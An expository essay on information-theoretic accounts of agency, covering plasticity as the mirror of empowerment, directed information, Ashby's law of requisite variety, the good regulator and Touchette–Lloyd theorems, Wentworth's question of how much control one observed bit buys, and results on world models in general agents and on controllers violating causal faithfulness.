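Massey's definition requires two sequences of equal length that begin at the first step. Abel and colleagues wanted to measure how observations in one period affect actions in another, so they defined generalized directed information. Write O[a:b] for the observations from step a to step b, and suppose that the observation comes first in each step. Then

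I(O[a:b] → A[c:d]) = Σ I(O[a:min(b,i)]; Aᵢ | O[1:a−1], A[1:i−1])

summed over i from max(a,c) to d. For each action in the second window, the formula includes the observations from the first window that have already happened. It treats all earlier actions as known, along with any observations from before the first window. This excludes some false flows. If the very first observation determines both what the agent sees at step 3 and what it does at step 4, the match between the two adds nothing. When both windows run from 1 to n, the formula gives Massey's measure, and a conservation law of the same form holds for any pair of windows.

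The plasticity of an agent in a given environment is the generalized directed information from its observations to its actions. For a set of environments, the agent's plasticity is the largest value it has in any one of them. In a later summary of their work, Abel and colleagues recall that the psychologist William James used the word in 1890 for a structure that yields to an influence but is "strong enough not to yield all at once". Neuroscientists use it for changes in neural circuits, and machine-learning researchers for a network's ability to keep learning.

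Plasticity is positive exactly when, at some step in the window, knowing the observations reduces the uncertainty about the agent's action:

H(Aᵢ | O[1:a−1], A[1:i−1]) > H(Aᵢ | O[a:min(b,i)], O[1:a−1], A[1:i−1])

An agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity, and so does one whose actions depend only on the time or on its own past actions. Plasticity can be positive even if the agent's rule is deterministic. For example, a thermostat that switches on whenever its sensor reads "cold" has positive plasticity if the readings are unpredictable.

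In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Hadi reports on a March 2026 talk where Abel described some small tests. In one, an agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown odds. It usually picked the one that seemed better, but with probability ε it picked at random. Its plasticity fell as ε rose and reached zero at ε = 1, where its choices no longer depended on its winnings. In another, agents that started with optimistic estimates of both machines tried more options, and more information flowed from their actions to their observations.

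Abel pointed out in the talk that an agent with a fixed policy can have positive plasticity. The thermostat's action changes with the temperature, even though its rule stays the same. To measure changes in the rule, one can replace the actions in the formula with the agent's successive policies. The thermostat's plasticity is then zero.

Positive flow from an earlier window of observations to a later window of actions does not always mean that the agent remembers something. Suppose a thermostat has no memory, a timer keeps its heater off until noon, and the room is either cold all day or warm all day. The nine o'clock reading then predicts whether the heater comes on at noon, so the flow from that reading to the noon action is positive, even though the information was preserved by the room and not the thermostat. This can happen because the formula does not condition on the observations between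 the two windows.

### The environment as an agent

Abel and colleagues define an agent as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history, and an environment as a rule that gives the probability of each observation after any history. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns each definition into the other. The agent's plasticity therefore equals the environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. This is what they mean by calling plasticity the "mirror" of empowerment.

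When Alice and Bob play poker, each player's actions are the other's observations. The influence of Alice's bets on Bob's play is therefore both her empowerment and his plasticity. This follows from the definitions alone. A useful consequence is that every agent has zero empowerment in an environment that doesn't respond to its actions.

For a single agent in a single environment, Abel and colleagues use "empowerment" for the actual flow, I(A → O), without maximizing over policies. Below, "outward flow" means this quantity, and "empowerment" still means the capacity.

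### The limit on the sum

By the conservation law, plasticity and outward flow between the same two windows add up to a mutual information, which cannot exceed the entropy of the actions or that of the observations. If there are |A| possible actions and |O| possible observations at each step, then

plasticity + outward flow ≤ min(number of actions × log₂|A|, number of observations × log₂|O|)

A robot with a detailed camera and eight possible movements is limited to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per movement for both flows together.

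Abel and colleagues give the window lengths as b − a and d − c, but a window from step a to step b has b − a + 1 entries. The machine with the arrow and the lamp involves two presses and two observations, each with two possibilities. The printed formula gives a limit of 1 bit, but the actual total is 1.53 bits. With the correct count, the limit is 2 bits and the argument works.

To illustrate the tension between the two flows, they describe a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. The mouse sees only the light in its current room. In the leftmost room, a coin toss determines the light and the lever does nothing. The lever becomes more effective with each room to the right, and in the last room it always works. The mouse receives the most new information in the leftmost room, where it has no control, and has the most control in the rightmost room, where it learns nothing about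 the coin even if the coin's bias changes over time.

A simplified version gives exact figures. The lever has two positions, on and off, and the mouse stays in one room and sets the lever at every step. When the lever fails, a fair coin flip determines whether the light is on.

| Chance that the lever works | Highest plasticity per step | Highest outward flow per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
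| 25% | 0.95 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 50% | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 75% | 0.54 bits | 0.46 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A mouse has the highest plasticity when it always sets the lever to match the last light, and the highest outward flow when it tosses a coin each time to set the lever. A mouse that ignores the light has zero plasticity even in the left-hand room, so the room only determines how much plasticity is possible.

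According to Hadi, Abel stressed that an agent has to give up one flow to gain the other only when it is near the limit. An agent with little of either can increase both. The limit applies to actual flows, not to what the agent could do under another policy.

### The two switches

In the two-switch example, suppose the agent first sees D, then sets its own switch A, and finally sees the light Y = D xor A. Its plasticity is I(D;A), and the information flowing from its action to its next observation is I(A;Y|D).

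| Policy | Plasticity | Outward flow | Light is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50% of the time |
| Copy D, with one error in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 90% of the time |
| Copy D exactly | 1 bit | 0 bits | 100% of the time |

An agent that wants the light off does better in each successive row, but its outward flow falls, reaching zero when it controls the light perfectly. The 0.47 bits of outward flow in the middle row come entirely from the agent's mistakes. Empowerment is 1 bit under all three policies. In the last row, plasticity is also 1 bit, so the two sum to 2 bits, although the actual flows can sum to at most 1 bit.

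An agent with a deterministic rule has zero outward flow, even if it is steering a ship. Its past observations determine its actions, so once those observations are known, the actions add no information about what it will observe next.

### Deterministic environments

The mirror result implies that an agent's plasticity is zero in every deterministic environment. Suppose a walker follows arrows on the floor of a maze. If the arrows were reversed, she would go the other way. But the same moves always lead to the same arrows, so anyone who knows her moves already knows what she has seen. Her observations therefore provide no further information about her actions, and her plasticity is zero.

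Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem puzzling, but reply that a deterministic environment could not have turned out differently, so the agent has no alternatives to respond to. They suggest thinking of plasticity relative to a set of environments, each produced by an intervention, such as changing the labels in a learning task.

Their definition does not quite achieve this, because it calculates plasticity separately in each environment and takes the largest value. If the set contains one maze with arrows to the left and another with arrows to the right, plasticity is zero in both, so the largest value is also zero, even though the walker behaves differently in the two mazes. To get a positive value, we have to add an environment in which one of the two mazes is selected at random. Her second move then depends on an arrow that her first move did not determine. According to Hadi,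 Abel himself warned against treating these flows as causal effects, because the two can differ.

Abel and colleagues also propose measuring the flow from observations to the agent's internal states. For instance, a walker at a fork tosses a coin to choose left or right, sees where she ends up and remembers it. If her internal state records what she saw but not the coin toss, the flow into her memory is 1 bit, even though her choice fully determines what she sees. This variant fits the usual meaning of plasticity in neuroscience better, because it covers learning that has not yet affected behaviour. But if her choice is itself deterministic, the walk can happen in only one way, so all entropies are zero and so is this measure, however much she learns.

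### Maximising plasticity

In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (September 2026), Jeremy Lucas and Doina Precup work out how an agent could maximise its plasticity. A Bellman equation, the standard tool of reinforcement learning, expresses the value of a situation as the immediate gain plus the discounted value of what follows. If s and a are the last state and action, and s′ and a′ the next ones, their equation is

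V(s,a) = max over π of the average of [ log₂ (π(a′|s,a,s′) / q(a′|s,a)) + γV(s′,a′) ]

where π is the policy, q(a′|s,a) is how often the agent takes action a′ when averaged over all possible next states, and the discount factor γ is 0.9 in their experiments. The logarithm is large when the agent takes an action in the state that has just occurred but rarely takes it in the others. Its average is the mutual information between the next state and the next action, given the last state and action. The agent thus gains most by going where the next state is hard to predict and giving different states different responses.

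The choices for all possible next states must be made together, because q depends on all of them. Lucas and Precup prove that repeated updates converge and that at least one optimal policy is always deterministic. Their proof of the second result treats q as fixed, although q depends on the policy. The result is still correct, because mutual information is convex in the channel for fixed input probabilities.

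The first test of the equation used a world with two states and two actions, where the actions give much more control in one state than in the other. The agent reached about 0.92 of a possible 1 bit of plasticity and 0 bits of outward flow. Any deterministic policy has zero outward flow, so this result is not evidence of a conflict specific to this world. In another test, the agent steered along a five-lane road in a random side wind. The agent's value was lowest when it tried to leave the road from an outer lane, where the edge limited the effect of the wind.

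In a third test, the agent could choose between two rooms. In one, it could move freely and each move had a predictable result. In the other, every action took it to a random place in the room. The agent crossed a bridge to the random room, where it could respond to each new position with a different move, although its moves did not affect where it went next.

It is hard to call this adaptation, because an agent usually adapts by changing its behaviour to suit its circumstances, and in the noisy room no behaviour suits them better than any other. An arbitrary table that assigns a direction to each position can have as much plasticity as a rule for finding food. The table also never changes, so an agent can have the highest possible plasticity without learning anything. This is a problem because the researchers wanted to keep agents able to learn over a long life. Plasticity in this sense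 is better read as responsiveness, meaning how much actions depend on unpredictable observations, whether or not that dependence is useful.

The experiments do not show exactly what an agent would do if it maximised directed information itself. Lucas and Precup acknowledge that their value differs from the original measure, since policies with the same value differed in total plasticity. Their equation discounts the future and treats the previous state as known, while directed information does neither. But the incentive to seek noise does not depend on these differences. Plasticity is zero by definition in a predictable world, so an agent that maximises it has to look for unpredictability.

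### Are two flows enough for an agent?

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if both its plasticity and its empowerment are above zero, meaning that it can both adapt and steer. Under this conjecture, a stone, a clock that ignores its surroundings and a camera that only records are not agents. They leave a full analysis to later work, and Abel said in his talk that the two quantities were not meant as a complete account of agency, because they leave out goals, intentions and internal models.

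The conjecture gives strange results if "empowerment" means the actual outward flow. A thermostat that always responds correctly to its sensor is deterministic, so its outward flow is zero and it does not count as an agent. If a loose wire occasionally makes the heater misfire at random, the outward flow becomes positive and the faulty thermostat counts as an agent. A deterministic program that solves a deterministic puzzle has zero flow in both directions, so it does not count as an agent either.

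Using capacities instead avoids these results, because capacities depend on what would happen under other policies and in other environments. But the conjecture then excludes very little. Even a doorbell would qualify, since pressing the button makes it ring, and the ringing can affect whether the visitor presses again.

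## How much control one bit of observation can buy

An agent usually senses its surroundings in order to control something, so better observations should allow better control. How much better depends on what counts as control. If control means making an outcome more predictable, n bits of observation can remove at most n bits of uncertainty beyond what a policy could remove without observing anything. If it means being able to choose among many outcomes, a single bit of observation can add half a million bits of control.

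### Ashby's law of requisite variety

An early limit of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published his law of requisite variety: to keep an outcome steady, a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the different disturbances.

Suppose a ferry may meet any of eight currents. With the rudder in a fixed position, each current carries the ferry to a different landing point. If the pilot has only two rudder positions, at most two of the eight currents can lead to the same landing point, one for each position. However well he steers, the ferry will have at least 8/2 = 4 possible landing points. In bits, the variety of outcomes is at least log₂ 8 − log₂ 2 = 2.

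A pilot with eight rudder positions could always reach the same jetty, but only if he chose the position to suit the current. The law has a version in entropies that takes this into account. If X is the disturbance, A the response and X′ the outcome, then

H(X′) ≥ H(X) − I(X;A)

If all eight currents are equally likely and the pilot ignores them, I(X;A) = 0 and all 3 bits of uncertainty remain, no matter how many rudder positions he has.

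Both versions assume that, for a fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. This assumption would fail if the riverbank funnelled every current towards the same jetty, because the ferry would then arrive there without a pilot.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Roger Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the regulators that minimize the entropy of the outcome is deterministic. Its response A is a function h(X) of the system's state X. The "model" in the title is this function h.

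That is much less than most people mean by a model. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* points out that Conant and Ashby show only that such a regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state of the system and then chooses its response, so the regulator doesn't have to work out the state internally. In the two-switch example, a mechanical linkage that moves the agent's switch along with the world's switch keeps the light off, so it is a perfect regulator. Its response is a function of D, but it contains nothing we would normally call a model of the staircase. If one response is best in every state, a regulator that never moves also satisfies the theorem.

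The paper is also hard to follow. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* quotes the mathematician John Baez, who got stuck on the paper's unusual notation and unclear hypotheses and wrote down his own guess at its main idea. The post also proposes a stronger theorem in which the regulator's information has to pass through a bottleneck. Under fairly general conditions, an optimal regulator that keeps no more information than it needs must then build an internal model.

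### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Ashby's law does not cover environments that reduce uncertainty by themselves, such as a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. Touchette and Lloyd allow for this by comparing sighted policies with blind ones. Let X be the state of the environment before the agent acts, A the action and X′ the state afterwards. Their main theorem is

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A)

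Here ΔH = H(X) − H(X′) is the entropy the agent's policy removes, and I(X;A) is the information its action carries about the initial state. ΔH_blind is the most entropy any blind policy can remove, starting from any distribution of initial states. For the marble in the bowl, a blind policy can do as well as any other, so good performance is no evidence of sensing.

We can find ΔH_blind by considering only policies that always take the same action. A blind policy that chooses at random adds uncertainty to the result, so it can't do better than the best of the actions it chooses from.

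The proof has four steps:

1. Take all the cases in which the sighted policy chooses a particular action a. In these cases the initial state has the distribution p(x|a). The environment responds just as it would to a blind policy that always chose a and started from this distribution, so H(X|A=a) − H(X′|A=a) ≤ ΔH_blind.
2. Average over the actions: H(X|A) − H(X′|A) ≤ ΔH_blind.
3. Learning the action cannot increase the average uncertainty about the result, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|A). Therefore H(X|A) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_blind.
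4. Add I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A) to both sides. The left side becomes H(X) − H(X′) = ΔH, which gives the theorem.

In the first step, the agent's observation narrows down the initial state, so each action acts on a different distribution from the original one. The blind maximum therefore has to cover every starting distribution.

If every fixed action only rearranges the states, no blind policy can remove entropy, so ΔH_blind is zero and the theorem reduces to the entropy version of Ashby's law.

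### When the limit is exact

In the two-switch example, the initial state is D and the final state is the light. If the agent's switch is fixed in either position, the light copies or inverts D, which leaves the entropy unchanged, so ΔH_blind = 0. When D is a fair coin toss and the agent copies it, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0 and I(D;A) is 1 bit, so the two sides of the theorem are equal.

Touchette and Lloyd also consider a controller that sometimes misreads the state. The table applies their calculation to an agent that copies D, for two probabilities that D is up.

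| Probability that D is up | Copying errors | I(D;A) | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 50% | One in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 10% | None | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 10% | One in ten | 0.21 bits | 0 bits |

In the last row the agent has 0.21 bits of information and gains nothing from it, because the light is off 90% of the time whether the agent leaves its switch down or copies D with one error in ten.

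The control gained from a reading also depends on how the agent uses it. Suppose an object's position follows a bell curve, and a sensor's errors follow another with a third of the variance. A reading then carries ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit of information about the position. If a controller tries to return the object to the centre by moving it back by the full reading, it removes ½ log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits of uncertainty about the position, because the sensor's error remains. Touchette and Lloyd show that a smaller correction does better. Moving the object back by three quarters of the reading removes the full bit.

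### The five-bit game

*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, uses a guessing game to show how far performance can fall below the limit. A computer picks a string of five binary digits at random, and the player enters a string, aiming to make the computer's output as predictable as possible. If the two strings match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked.

A player who sees none of the digits can enter 11111 every time. The output is then 00000 with probability 2/32, and each of the other 30 possible strings has probability 1/32. Its entropy is (2/32) × 4 + (30/32) × 5 = 4.938 bits, barely less than the original 5 bits. A player who sees the first few digits can copy them and fill in the rest with ones.

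The theorem requires ΔH_blind, the most entropy a player can remove without observing anything. A blind player does best when the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability. In that case, entering 11111 always produces 00000, which removes 1 bit. The last column of the table is the entropy removed minus this bit, which is the theorem's lower bound on the player's information.

| Digits seen | Output entropy | Entropy removed | Information the theorem guarantees |
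|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.938 bits | 0.063 bits | 0 bits |
| 1 | 4.851 bits | 0.149 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 4.637 bits | 0.363 bits | 0 bits |
| 3 | 4.108 bits | 0.892 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 | 2.829 bits | 2.171 bits | 1.171 bits |
| 5 | 0 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits |

The fifth digit alone removes 2.829 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total benefit of all the information, not the benefit of each additional bit. The early digits help little until the player has the rest.

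For a player who sees four digits, the guarantee of 1.171 bits is far below the true figure of 4. *Proof Explained* gives two ways to improve it. One is to keep the quantity that step 3 of the proof discards, which is I(X′;A), the information that the final state shares with the action:

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A) − I(X′;A)

In this game I(X′;A) is 1.891 bits, because a wrong guess leaves the first four digits visible in the output. The guarantee rises to 3.06 bits. But calculating I(X′;A) requires a record of the agent's actions, and anyone with such a record and the initial states can usually calculate I(X;A) directly.

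The other way is to test the same policy with different initial states. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the player who copies four digits and adds a 1 is always right. She removes all 4 bits of entropy, so the theorem guarantees at least 3 bits of information.

A harsher version of the game shows why the blind maximum must be calculated over all starting distributions, not just the actual one. After a wrong guess, the computer now outputs a random string other than 00000. Suppose it picks one of two strings with equal probability. A player who sees which one it picked has 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. A blind player guesses wrong half the time and raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3.48 bits, a reduction of −2.48 bits. If ΔH_blind were −2.48 bits, the theorem would limit the sighted player to −1.48 bits, but she removes 1 bit. Over all starting distributions,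 the blind maximum is zero, which a blind player reaches when the computer always picks the same string, so the correct limit is 1 bit.

### Information that buys nothing

A player of the original game could see all five digits and enter the opposite string, changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0. Her entry reveals the computer's string completely, so I(X;A) = 5 bits. But it never matches, so the output is always the computer's string and its entropy stays at 5 bits. She does slightly worse than a blind player who always enters 11111.

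The theorem therefore implies that if a policy removes more entropy than any blind policy could, its actions must carry information about the initial state. But we can't conclude that a policy controls anything just because its actions carry this information.

Even the valid inference often fails to give a lower bound above zero, because entropy does not distinguish good results from bad ones. Suppose a walker has an errand to run and it rains on half of all days. She can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. She succeeds if she goes out with an umbrella in the rain or without one in dry weather, and fails otherwise. If she succeeds 99% of the time, her choice must carry at least 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits of information about the weather. But a blind policy of always staying at home guarantees failure, and a guaranteed failure has zero entropy, so ΔH_blind is 1 bit and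 the theorem does not guarantee that her choice carries any information.

Replacing entropy with expected utility, the average value of the results, doesn't help, because it makes the theorem trivial. Any policy's average gain is a weighted average over pairs of an initial state and an action, so it can't exceed the gain from the best pair. A blind policy that always takes that pair's action achieves this gain if the environment always starts in that pair's state. The blind maximum is taken over every starting distribution, so no sighted policy can beat it, and the bound holds without the information term.

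### Choosing an outcome

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can make possible. He treated optimisation as the ability to choose an outcome. The agent receives a random goal G and an observation O that is independent of G, then chooses an action. The action and O together produce an outcome Y. If the agent steers well, someone who sees only the outcome can work out the goal. Wentworth therefore defined the number of bits of optimisation as the maximum of the mutual information I(G;Y) over all ways of choosing actions. For an agent that can't see O, this is the capacity of the channel from actions to outcomes.

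He conjectured that seeing O could raise this number by at most the number of bits in O. The two switches fit the conjecture. When D is a fair coin toss, an agent that can't see D has no empowerment over the light. An agent that sees D can always set the light as the goal requires, so one bit of observation raises the capacity from 0 to 1 bit.

But a lock with a password is a counterexample to the conjecture. The agent submits a million-bit message along with a guess at a random 50-bit password. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message. If it is wrong, the outcome is zero. Without the password, a guess succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, and the capacity is about a million times that, or one billionth of a bit. Observing the password raises the capacity to a million bits, so 50 bits of observation add nearly a million bits of capacity.

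Each additional digit of the password the agent observes doubles its chance of guessing the rest, and so doubles the capacity. The first digit adds about a billionth of a bit. With 49 digits the capacity is 500,000 bits, and the last digit adds another 500,000.

A second counterexample needs only one bit of observation. The agent submits a number between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1. A fair coin toss determines whether the environment accepts even or odd numbers, and the outcome is zero if the number has the wrong parity. An agent that can't see the coin loses half of its messages and has a capacity of about n/2 bits. An agent that sees the coin can always submit a number with the right parity, so it gives up only the last binary digit of its message and has a capacity of about n − 1 bits. For n = 20, one bit of observation raises the capacity from about 10 to about 19 bits.

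Wentworth's eventual guess, which he had not proved, was that one bit could at most roughly double the capacity, plus a small extra amount to cover cases like the light, where the capacity starts at zero.

### Locks in a reversible world

The extreme leverage in the password example depends on a lock. Physical laws can produce a lock even though they are reversible at the microscopic level and so never erase information.

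Let the whole world, including the agent's action and the outcome, be a tape of N bits. Its only operation is a controlled swap, which exchanges two bits if a third bit is 1. To build a lock with a one-bit password, we need a spare pair of bits that starts as 0, 1:

1. If the password bit is 1, swap the spare pair.
2. If the agent's guess is 1, swap the spare pair again.
3. If the second spare bit is now 1, swap the agent's message bit with the target bit.

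A correct guess causes zero or two swaps in the first two steps, so the spare pair ends up as 0, 1 and the message goes through. A wrong guess causes one swap, so the message stays where it was.

The target's old content moves to where the message was, and nothing is erased. The spare pair now depends on the password and the guess, so someone who doesn't know whether the two matched can no longer rely on it as a fresh 0, 1. The pair is used up like fuel, because the agent can make the target more predictable only by making something else less predictable.

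The agent also has to know how the lock works. Specifying one position on a tape of a million bits takes about 20 bits. The lock has three operations with three positions each, so describing it takes about 180 bits, and it moves only one bit of message. Such a description is worthwhile only when the laws are regular. A rule such as "if the guess is right, swap these two whole regions" takes few bits to describe, even if the regions are enormous.

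An agent gradually loses control if its knowledge of the laws has gaps. If it doesn't know a fraction u of the operations, each unknown operation may change a bit that it relies on. After t operations, the number of reliable bits is roughly proportional to e^(−ut/N). So reversibility doesn't limit how much control one bit of observation can give, but the agent needs fuel and prior knowledge to benefit from that bit.

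### Why the counterexamples leave the theorem intact

We can apply the Touchette–Lloyd theorem to the password. Let the initial state be the password, which has 50 bits of entropy, and let the final state be the outcome. A blind agent can always submit a message of a million zeros with its guess. The outcome is then zero whether or not the guess is right, so the agent removes all 50 bits. An agent that knows the password can't remove more. Seeing the password therefore doesn't increase the entropy an agent can remove, even though it adds nearly a million bits to the agent's ability to choose the outcome.

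The theorem concerns how predictable a policy makes the final state, whereas Wentworth's measure concerns how many final states the agent could bring about on request. As the agent pursues one random goal after another, the outcome becomes less predictable, and its entropy rises to a million bits. These bits come from the message, which was part of the agent's action from the start, and the password only allows them to affect the outcome.

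### Inferring a model of the world from performance

The player who entered the opposite string knew everything about the computer's string, but her policy did not suit the rules of the game. *Proof Explained* notes that the theorem concerns knowledge of the environment's state and leaves open whether a similar result holds for its dynamics, the rules by which states and actions lead to new states. Jonathan Richens and his co-authors have taken a different approach to dynamics. They proved that if an agent performs well on many tasks, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct how the environment works.

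Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision to maximise a known utility. The decision affects the utility but not the environment. The agent must do well even after interventions that change the environment, such as fixing a variable's value or shifting it, and under random mixtures of these interventions. They prove that, except in finely tuned special cases, if the agent chooses optimally after every such change, its choices determine the full causal Bayesian network of the variables that affect the utility.

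The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent wins a point for correctly guessing whether a switch D is up, without seeing it. D is normally up with an unknown probability q. An experimenter announces that she will force D up with probability p and otherwise leave it alone. The best guess changes from "down" to "up" when p + (1 − p)q = ½. If the agent changes its guess at p = 0.375, then q must be 0.2.

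For an agent that is not quite optimal, the same method gives an approximate network. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible, and when regret is small, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

Their theorem excludes agents whose actions change the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers such agents. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals such as "reach this state eventually" or "take this action and end up in that state", as well as sequences of goals and choices between them. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its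 longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

From the policy of any such agent, one can calculate an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. For instance, the agent might have to try an action many times and get a certain result either at most k times or more than k times. Its first move shows which outcome it treats as more likely. The value of k at which its choice changes gives an estimate of P.

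If P = ½, an agent with δ = 0 and n = 51 reveals P to within 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.01 requires n = 5,001. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate can still reveal P accurately if it maintains that rate for deep enough goals. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that clearly violated the competence assumptions.

The result does not extend to agents that are only good at producing immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals no useful limits on the probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely that is. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) later extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment's state and to settings with randomness, and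 shows that choices between two alternatives are enough.

These theorems show that an outsider could calculate the probabilities from the policy, but not that the agent stores them in a separate part of its memory or consults them when it plans. The good regulator theorem has the same limitation, though these theorems require much more of the policy. The linkage between the two switches passes Conant and Ashby's test, but these results don't apply to it because it can't pursue a new goal.

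None of these results uses mutual information, and restating them in those terms would not be easy. If the environment's rules are fixed, they have no entropy, so their mutual information with anything is zero. To measure knowledge of the rules in bits, we need a probability distribution over the rules the environment could have had. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) assumes a uniform distribution over all possible dynamics for an environment with n states and m actions. A deterministic policy that is optimal for any one non-constant reward then provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the dynamics.

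This is the most such a policy could provide, because there are only mⁿ ways to assign an action to each state. With ten states and four actions, the limit is 20 bits, while a full description of the dynamics consists of 360 independent probabilities. The policies of Richens and colleagues' goal-seeking agents reveal all 360 approximately, because they also specify what to do for many other goals.

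The two-switch example shows how little a single task may require. An agent that copies D keeps the light off whatever the probability that D is up. If D is equally likely to be up or down, the agent's action carries one bit of information about D's position, but that probability can't be inferred from its policy.

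## When an action matters but shares no information with its effect

An agent that copies the world's switch keeps the light off, yet its switch shares no information with the light, because a constant has no entropy and so shares information with nothing. If the agent instead sets its switch by tossing a coin, the switch still shares no information with the light, but for a different reason. The light now varies, and moving the switch always changes it, but nobody can tell how the switch affects the light without also knowing the position of the world's switch.

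### A variable that hardly varies

On a hilly road, a car's cruise control raises and lowers the engine's power to keep the speed at 100 km/h. A log of power and speed would contain no sign that one affects the other.

Real controllers leave small errors, but the information can still vanish. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller with two equations:

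dO/dt = k(R − P)
P = O + D

In the car, P is the speed, R the speed the driver has set, O the engine's contribution and D the contribution of hills and wind. The controller increases its output O while P is below R and reduces it while P is above R. It senses P but not D.

Kennaway set R to 0 and the gain k to 100, so the controller corrects a sudden disturbance in about 0.01 seconds. The disturbance varied smoothly and randomly on a timescale of about one second. Over a run of 1,000 seconds, the disturbance's standard deviation was 23.2 times that of the controlled variable.

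| Pair of variables | Direct causal link | Correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes | 0.002 | About 0 bits |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 | 0.001 bits |
| Output and disturbance | No | −0.999 | 4.5 bits |

Kennaway reports only the correlations r. The last column gives the mutual information calculated from them as I = −½ log₂(1 − r²), which assumes the variables are jointly Gaussian. Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero for runs of this length. The correlations are therefore close to zero wherever there is a direct causal link and almost perfect where there is none.

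The controller's only input, P, carries almost no information about the disturbance, but the output carries 4.5 bits because the controller adds up its errors over time. The sum reveals the disturbance even though each error on its own does not.

The 4.5 bits also measure how well the controller works. Since P = O + D, anyone who knows O is exactly as uncertain about D as about P, so

I(O;D) = H(D) − H(P) + I(O;P)

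The last term is about zero, so the information between output and disturbance equals the entropy the controller removes, log₂ 23.2 = 4.5 bits. Information between an action and a disturbance is therefore a useful sign of control when the action seems unrelated to the controlled variable. It doesn't prove control, because the player who entered the opposite of every digit in the five-bit game had 5 bits of information and controlled nothing.

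### Why controllers violate Faithfulness

Many methods for inferring causes from observational data treat independence as evidence against a causal link. They rely on the Faithfulness assumption, which is that variables are independent, with or without conditioning on others, only where the causal diagram requires it. Kennaway sums it up as "no causation without correlation".

The textbook violation of Faithfulness involves two effects that cancel out. Running burns energy, but it also makes people hungry. If a runner eats exactly as much extra as she burns, her weight will be unrelated to how far she runs. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives a general version in which X¹ affects X³ both directly and through X². If the direct effect has strength 1 and the two steps of the indirect route have strengths α and β, the effects cancel when αβ = −1. Exact cancellation has probability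 zero if the strengths are random, which is the usual defence of Faithfulness. But with limited data, a near-cancellation looks the same as an exact one, and the paper cites work by Uhler and others showing that this makes violations a bigger problem than researchers had assumed.

A controller can produce this pattern of correlations without any coincidence. Doubling the gain of Kennaway's controller or running it for longer would leave the pattern unchanged, provided the disturbance stayed slow compared with the controller. Andersen argues in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* that evolved systems are highly likely to violate Faithfulness because they have mechanisms for maintaining equilibria, such as a steady body temperature.

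Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, reaches a similar conclusion from the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. He argues that the governor's violations of faithfulness have a different causal structure from cancelling paths, so the usual defence of the assumption doesn't cover them. But he does not think they undermine causal inference, because models at different timescales can still represent the system correctly. Researchers can use this solution only if they can observe the system at the right timescale.

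### Can better data bring the link back?

Correlation detects only linear relationships, whereas mutual information is zero only if the variables are independent. Kennaway illustrates the difference with a capacitor, in which the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. Over a long run, the voltage rises through each level about as often as it falls, so voltage and current are uncorrelated. But if the voltage follows a sine wave, plotting current against voltage traces an ellipse, and their mutual information would be above zero.

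Kennaway then let the voltage vary smoothly and at random. Measurements taken close together still revealed the link, because successive voltages show how fast the voltage is changing. When the measurements were so far apart that successive voltages were unrelated, all the mutual information disappeared as well. The result should also hold for the controller, which has the same mathematical form because with R = 0 the controlled variable is −1/100 of the output's rate of change, but Kennaway demonstrates it only for the capacitor.

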